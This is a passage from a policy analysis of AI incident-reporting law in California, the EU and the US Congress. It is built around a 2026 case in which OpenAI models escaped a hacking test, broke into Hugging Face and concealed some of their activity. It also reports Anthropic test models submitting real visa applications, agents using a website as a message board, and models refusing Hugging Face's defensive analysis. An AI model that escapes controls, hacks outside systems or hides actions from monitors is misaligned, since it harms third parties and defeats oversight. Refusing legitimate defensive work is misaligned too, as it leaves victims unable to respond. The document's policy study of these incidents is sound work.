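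The law's exclusion for evaluations probably does not cover the one OpenAI was running, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes evaluations of that kind. The exclusion appears only in the clause on deception and applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company.

The last requirement, that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to judge. Arnold and Llerena point out that a breach with little damage falls far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and these models did both while concealing some of their activity. The law doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so a developer that already expected its models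 to behave like this could argue that the breach demonstrated nothing new.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrow view, saying the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, which strengthen the case that OpenAI had to report the breach but don't make it certain.

### Internal use and the computation threshold

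Internal use of a model does not exempt a breach from California's law. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development and use as well as its release, and a developer reporting an incident must state whether it involved internal use. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. But they largely decide what to assess, so a company that assesses these risks less thoroughly has less to report.

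The computation threshold is a more serious obstacle. A developer must report only incidents that involve its frontier models, and is "encouraged" to report others. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, notes that public data does not establish whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach was above the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, so if it is above the threshold, it may not matter whether the other model was.

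This problem will probably grow as developers learn to do more with less computation. Suppose a hacking ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today, and that number halves every year. In two years, a model with the same ability would need 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below SB 53's threshold, so its developer would not have to report what the model did. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the threshold each year, but only the legislature can change it.

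OpenAI would very probably have had to report the breach under the bill of July 2025. Damage to property was enough under the clause on loss of control, and the clause on deception did not mention catastrophic risk. The bill also covered all of a developer's general-purpose models if it had trained at least one above the threshold, so the size of the unreleased model would not have mattered. If the bill had not been narrowed that summer, the law would probably have clearly covered the first major incident after it took effect.

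Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach too. That is harder to judge, partly because the bill's coverage also depended on a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Applying the EU definition

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, explain that legislators had written the AI Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, which are products built around a model, and did not adapt it when they added duties for the models themselves. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

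- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law. The public record also does not point to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. Theft of customers' personal data by the models could change that, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. When KQED reported on the breach in July, it was still unclear whether the models had taken any.

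The remaining possibility is harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch say that "property" here appears to mean physical objects, at least when the definition applies to AI systems, and the breach damaged none. The EU therefore leaves out the breach because its rules probably do not count data as property, even though they require only serious harm. California counts intangible property but leaves out the breach because its rules require enormous damage.

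The European Commission has tried to fill this gap. Its guidelines on general-purpose models count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The examples are cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model's weights leave a secure environment, possibly because the model itself copied them out. Bastians and Herbosch infer from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, so the guidelines arguably cover the attack on Hugging Face.

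This inference is reasonable, but it extends the example. A model that copies itself out breaches its own developer's security, whereas Hugging Face's servers belong to another company. The escape from OpenAI's test environment therefore fits the Commission's wording better than the later attack on Hugging Face. The EU's code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, supports a broader reading because signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to it.

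Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The guidelines give the Commission's own interpretation of the Act, and the code is voluntary. A company could argue that the Commission cannot add a kind of harm that legislators left out. The Commission could reply that these reports are meant to tell regulators about systemic risks, and that EU courts consider a law's purpose as well as its words.

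### Models that are not on the market

The AI Act applies to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and whether it covers purely internal models is uncertain. OpenAI said the unreleased model was "not intended for public release". If that model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply.

GPT-5.6 Sol gives the EU a stronger claim. OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the models broke into Hugging Face. Some legal scholars also think that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, which would make the release date less important. Bastians and Herbosch argue that once Sol's part in the breach triggers the duty to report, the report has to cover the unreleased model too, because it would otherwise omit the model most responsible.

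The EU's claim thus depends on which models OpenAI happened to test, and when. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, or finished it a month earlier, the danger would have been much the same, but the duty to report would have been much more doubtful. Developers usually test their most capable models before release, often with some safeguards switched off, so a rule that applies only from release misses a risky period.

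### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI informed the AI Office about the breach. This shows that the EU's system can get information to a regulator, but not whether the law required the report. A company may report because it believes it must, or because it would rather not argue in public about whether it must. Under the code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company risks little by reporting an event that is already known, and Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause.

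OpenAI's handling of less publicised incidents is a better test of the rules. In May 2026 its agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers revealed this in September, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board.

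If OpenAI is right about RubyGems, the incident may not have been serious enough to report. But the AI Office could not judge that for itself until outsiders found the incident. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, which would be consistent with all three cases.

The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their agents hacked outside organisations. It considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

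### A trial on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they assessed the rules as they stood in April 2026, three months before the breach. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, they drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, borrowing from rules on disease, finance and nuclear safety. They applied the criteria to ten recorded incidents and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert", which means that sharing information is enough, and three as "discard".

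The incidents that escalated included a state-sponsored hacking campaign that had used Anthropic's Claude, and the Grok deepfakes. Those that did not included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which AI's role was unconfirmed. These results reflect the researchers' own criteria and do not measure how well any law works. But the exercise helped the researchers identify several ways the EU and California rules are likely to miss incidents.

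Most of the rules apply only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see that its model has helped someone work on a biological weapon, or that someone has stolen the weights, but any resulting harm would occur outside its systems. By contrast, World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox, whether or not it has spread. The criteria from Gomez and colleagues likewise don't require confirmed harm for weapons assistance, stolen weights or loss of control. Under those criteria, the Hugging Face breach would probably have been escalated as a loss of control, although nobody was hurt.

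Another weakness is that the rules assess each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and no single image would count as a catastrophe. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures with the same cause. For slow harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate of harm and requiring a report when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

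The study's researchers chose the ten incidents themselves, and other assessors might have classified them differently. The deepfakes scored 3 out of 5 for severity in each category of harm, below the 4 normally needed to escalate an incident on severity, but were escalated because the researchers judged all the images together. The study also mistakenly quotes a slightly wider definition that SB 53 uses for whistleblower protection. That definition includes stolen weights that lead to property damage, which the reporting duty leaves out, so the correct text would have strengthened the researchers' point.

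### The case for leaving some events out

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all the security problems an AI company might have. That position is reasonable. Every large company deals with phishing emails and stolen laptops, and an emergency agency that received a report on each could easily overlook a serious incident. Reports also take up engineers' time, often while they are still trying to contain the problem, and the collected reports would be a valuable target for hackers.

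A wide reporting duty could also discourage companies from monitoring their models, since a company that finds fewer problems has fewer to report. Arnold and Llerena, who want more reporting, accept that badly designed duties can have this effect. They suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, and a brief first notice with details to follow.

A legislature can require developers to report breaches like the OpenAI–Hugging Face one without making them report every phishing email. Suppose a developer has 2,000 security events a year, a model exceeds its limits in five of them, and each report costs $20,000 to write and review. Reporting only those five would cost $100,000 a year, compared with $40 million for reporting all 2,000.

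| What the developer must report | Reports a year | Reports that matter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every security event | 2,000 | 5 | $40 million |
| Events in which a model gets past its developer's controls or enters an outside system | 20 | 5 | $400,000 |
| Events that kill or injure someone | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The numbers are invented, but the spokesperson's objection applies much more to the first row than to the second. At $400,000 a year, the narrower duty would pay for itself if the reports helped prevent one $10 million loss every 25 years.

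Reporting also should not depend on whether an event demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe, because a developer often cannot tell without investigating. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports should produce this information, so the law should not require a developer to have it before reporting. A developer can usually tell much sooner whether its model has entered another company's systems. Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend a definition that covers incidents like the breach.

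## What lawmakers did after the 2026 frontier AI incidents, and what can be prepared in advance

Newsom signed that order on 18 September 2026. Members of Congress had introduced bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and they proposed more in the autumn as developers disclosed further incidents. By early December, none of the main responses had given developers a new duty backed by a penalty.

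### Bills that were already drafted

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models had carried out the breach. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) called it one of the few bipartisan proposals on the risks of advanced AI.

The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to keep the ability to cut off users or shut a system down. They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days. If DHS decided that such an incident had occurred, it could order a shutdown. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine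 of up to $20 million a day.

In the same week, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors.

The breach probably had little effect on the wording of the Kill Switch Act. Lieu's published copy of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI took responsibility. Other proposals also predate OpenAI's disclosure. Moran's draft of a separate bill, the House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is dated 23 June, and Senator Mark Warner had already proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release. The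 breach drew attention to these proposals and perhaps brought them forward sooner, much as Kingdon would predict.

On 21 August, OpenAI said California should strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers or accessing confidential information. The company also asked for stricter cybersecurity requirements during development.

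Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could build a "moat" around OpenAI, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules in 2025. Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be necessary anyway.

### California's order and the Senate hearing

California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but put no duties on developers itself. It listed four changes to consider: placing independent verifiers inside large developers' offices, having outsiders check the safety documents that developers must already file, requiring a kill switch for frontier models, and making developers report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model. Kuang (2026) pointed out in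 *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

The order also set deadlines for carrying out laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. The agency must publish criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027. These organisations would assess AI models for safety, so a later law could require developers to use them and would not have to create them first.

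On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that hack. Its chair, the Republican Josh Hawley, wanted developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the senators that criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply when no human intended the attack. He recommended strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that the developer was at fault.

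By the next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

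### Twenty visa applications

The incident that led to the strongest federal statement did very little damage. In an Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Philadelphia police separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

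Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The next day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They added, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." Axios published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

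The statement cites no statute, does not define an incident and names no penalty. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, and President Trump had described his September accord with AI executives as only "morally binding". A court would therefore have little to enforce. Companies still have reason to comply because the government can pressure them in other ways. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, then lifted them after the company strengthened its safeguards.

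The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of building a system for reporting breaches, hacks and similar problems. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

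### Where the measures stand

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Feature it shares with the incidents | Main risks it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Bill in a House committee | Models that evade control | Biological misuse before anyone dies, slow loss of oversight |
| House audit bill, July | Bill, probably awaiting a new text | Weak security at a developer | Harmful manipulation |
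| OpenAI's request, 21 August | No legal force | Hacking during training and tests | Harmful manipulation, slow loss of oversight |
| Executive Order N-9-26, 18 September | Binds state agencies, which have delivered recommendations | Escape and loss of control | Biological near misses, harmful manipulation |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, about 1 October | Bill, introduced | Hacking by AI agents | Harm that involves no hacking |
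| CLAIM Act, 7 October | Draft | Harm to outsiders | Harm that nobody can trace to one developer |
| White House statement, 9 October | Officials call it mandatory, but name no penalty | Misuse of government systems | Unclear, since it does not define an incident |

The Kill Switch Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before the January deadline. If the bill lapses, he will be in a better position to try again, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

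The House audit bill is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including incident reporting. It could therefore have blocked the wider definition California wanted after the breach. Under an outline Trahan published on 19 November, states could keep stricter laws, but the sponsors have not released a revised bill.

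California's agency delivered its recommendations on time. They include state safety standards, independent testing from training to deployment, wider incident reporting and power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

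On 1 December Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. A special session would let the laws take effect immediately, but Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call one (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Becerra has promised "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

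### What the measures leave out

Most of these measures address the danger of a leading company's model getting out of control or hacking someone. The incidents are good evidence that this danger is real, but they give little reason to think other dangers matter less.

Newsom's order mentions people who apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons, but its request for a new definition of a critical safety incident names only loss of control. A developer that caught a customer trying to design a pathogen would still have no clear duty to report it to the state if nobody was hurt.

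The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement is the best example of a measure that goes beyond the incidents, since neither the breach nor the visa applications involved a model designing its successor. The cap addresses one way people could slowly lose oversight of AI, but not the more ordinary one, in which staff stop checking work that a model usually gets right.

An older bill has a much wider scope. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, before any of these incidents, and Blumenthal urged support for it at the hearing. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". These could include loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The list is reasonable for testing but would not work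 for a reporting duty with a 15-day deadline, because an erosion of civil liberties cannot be dated to a particular day.

Size thresholds leave out smaller systems. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point to a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models small enough to run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Anyone can download such models. The Kill Switch Act would not apply to such a worm unless it was built on a system that met the bill's thresholds, and there might be no company able to shut it down.

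### Act now, wait or prepare

Those who want rules before a disaster treat the breach as a warning. In *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot". He also said that most existing rules do not cover models that companies use internally. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure. Supporters of early rules argue that models are becoming more capable, so the next escape could do far more damage, and a legislature that starts drafting afterwards will be too late to prevent it.

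The best objection is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work, and a mistaken rule can be hard to remove. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has also argued that leading companies want complicated safety rules that only they can follow. OpenAI's request partly supports that suspicion. But the objection applies more to expensive safeguards than to reporting, and the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold exempts start-ups.

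Several Republicans at the Senate hearing would rather hold off on regulating. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst said that the United States must not fall behind China, and the administration had come into office promising a hands-off approach. There is also a scientific reason to wait, since rules based on a few incidents may target the wrong problem.

However, waiting only helps if the evidence arrives. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers' own announcements. Reporting laws were already in force in California and the EU. Anyone who wants to wait for better evidence therefore has good reason to support a reporting duty, which costs much less than a licensing system and would show whether stronger rules are necessary. Fear of China is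 a weaker argument against requiring reports than against limiting development.

A third approach is to accept that legislatures mostly act in a crisis and to have good proposals ready. The kill switch in Newsom's order came from SB 1047. If the bill's supporters had begun drafting only in July 2026, they would probably have had less to offer by September.

The main problem with this approach, which Roberta Romano raises in her criticism of crisis laws, is that supporters can attach an old proposal to a crisis it would not have prevented. For example, the Kill Switch Act's sponsors promoted it as an answer to the breach, which began in a test, but the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". The sponsors had ten days between the stamped draft and the bill's introduction to notice this. Preparing proposals in advance also favours those who can afford it, which large AI companies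 can more easily than most.

Small incidents can also make people complacent. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people tended to judge a near miss much like a success, and that information about near misses could lead them to take more risk. If models keep escaping and nobody gets hurt, politicians may conclude that escapes are harmless. So far they have not. The incidents of 2026 led to more proposals in four months than years of warnings had, though it is too early to tell how long politicians' interest will last. Some AI security experts had expected it to take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to move politicians.

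The more immediate worry is that a small incident will lead to the wrong rule. Hugging Face said American models had refused to help it analyse the attack, because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models, and said they would then have to do more to defend the organisations that lost access to them. People can therefore use the same breach to argue for opposite rules, and a government that tightened restrictions on every model could leave the next victim less able to defend itself.

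### Parts of a rule that legislators can design early

Legislators cannot know what the next incident will look like, but they can decide how a rule will change and who will investigate.

**Definitions that an agency can update.** The legislature sets the purpose of a definition and the factors to consider, and an agency changes the details by regulation. The Kill Switch Act would require DHS to update each year which companies and systems the act covers. The definition of a covered incident would stay fixed, although definitions of this kind caused most of the trouble in California. An early version of SB 53 had a similar limit, letting the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer", according to the California Assembly's analysis.

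The main objection is that an agency can also use this power to weaken a rule, as NHTSA did when it relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025. To reduce this risk, a statute could let the agency quickly add a type of incident for one year but require a full consultation before it removes one.

**Protection for those who report near misses.** Companies are more likely to report a near miss if doing so does not lead directly to a fine or publicity. SB 53 exempts incident reports and employees' reports from California's public records law, according to the copy of the statute on CounselStack. The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' non-public information from freedom-of-information requests and require DHS to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine.

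Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's model has entered an outside website and there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out. If exposure would cost the company $50 million, silence costs it $10 million on average. If reporting the incident would cost $15 million in fines and bad publicity, the company saves money by keeping quiet. Legislators can reverse this by waiving fines for prompt reports, so that a report costs $5 million. They can also punish concealment more heavily. If exposure after silence cost $100 million, silence would cost $20 million on average, which is more than the $15 million cost of reporting.

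The White House's response to Anthropic was a poor start, because other developers may conclude that it is safer not to look for such incidents. Anthropic found the incidents itself and reported them, but the task force publicly accused it of "fraudulent use" of government systems. The government did have a legitimate complaint about delay, since the first application dated from May. If reports are kept secret, other companies and researchers cannot learn from them. The agency could publish summaries without the company's name, as the American confidential reporting system for pilots does.

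Before the next incident, lawmakers could give investigators the power to compel evidence. GovAI says the investigations of some recent incidents, including the breach, were voluntary and too limited to answer important questions. EU rules do not require an outside investigation. The Kill Switch Act would let DHS demand documents and take testimony under oath, but the same department would decide whether to shut the system down. The NTSB, by contrast, cannot punish a company, so engineers can explain a mistake to it more freely.

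Investigators also need companies to keep the evidence. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for safety, recommended at the Senate hearing that developers preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This would serve much the same purpose as a flight recorder. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the model's weights and operating data only after DHS issued an emergency order, and by then the company might have deleted the records from the day of the incident.

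A sunset clause favours a rule's opponents once attention has faded. A review date can leave the rule in force while requiring the agency to publish evidence about it. For a reporting duty, that evidence should include how many reports the agency received, how many led to any action, and how many serious incidents it first learned of from a source other than a company's report. A high number of such incidents would suggest that the definition of a reportable incident was too narrow or that companies were ignoring the duty.

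### Testing a draft definition on six incidents

Drafters can also test a definition against several different incidents before a legislature votes on it. The Kill Switch Act's definition of a "covered incident" makes a useful example. The incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. It must also involve at least one of four things:

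- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

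The first two incidents in the table are real and the other four are invented. Throughout the table, we assume that the company and the system meet the bill's size thresholds.

| Incident | Covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models escape a hacking test and break into Hugging Face | Doubtful | The breach began in structured testing |
| A test model submits visa applications on a live website | Probably not | It happened in testing, and the model was doing its assigned task in the wrong place |
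| A released model helps a customer design a pathogen, and police intervene before anyone falls ill | Probably not | The model did what its user asked, and nobody died |
| A chatbot trained to keep people talking leaves thousands of users more isolated over a year | Probably not | The system pursued its developer's goal, and the damage is hard to add up |
| A developer lets AI check more and more of its safety records, until no employee can tell whether the checks are right | No | The system hides nothing, and nothing goes wrong on a particular day |
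| A released coding agent skips a software test and hides this from a monitoring program | Yes | Concealment counts even if it does no harm |

Only the last and least serious incident clearly meets the definition. DHS could argue that the breach also counts, because the models had left the controlled environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running, and that the bill does not define "other structured testing".

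The size thresholds may also exclude new models. The bill counts a company's revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means each model separately, a model would not count in the year of its release, when its developer has the least experience of how it behaves in use.

Suppose the drafters replaced the loss-of-control clause and the testing exemption with a simpler rule that required a company to report whenever its system, during testing or use, entered or acted on an outside computer system without permission. This would cover the breach and the visa applications, since the State Department's form is public but no one has permission to submit false applications through it. It would also cover trivial cases, such as an agent posting on a forum that forbids bots. The company could report those, and minor concealment like the coding agent's, as monthly totals,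 much as robotaxi companies report lesser crashes.

The new wording would still not cover the pathogen, the chatbot or the slow loss of oversight. The drafters could cover the pathogen case by requiring developers to report serious attempts to make a weapon, whether or not anyone is hurt. The other two harms develop slowly, so a duty to report single events will not cover them. Covering them would require developers to measure how often their chatbots harm users, and outside auditors to check regularly whether staff can still detect a model's mistakes.

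The revised definition covers the two real incidents partly because its wording was chosen to fit them. A fairer test would use incidents invented by people who had not seen the draft, including harmless ones that the definition should exclude.
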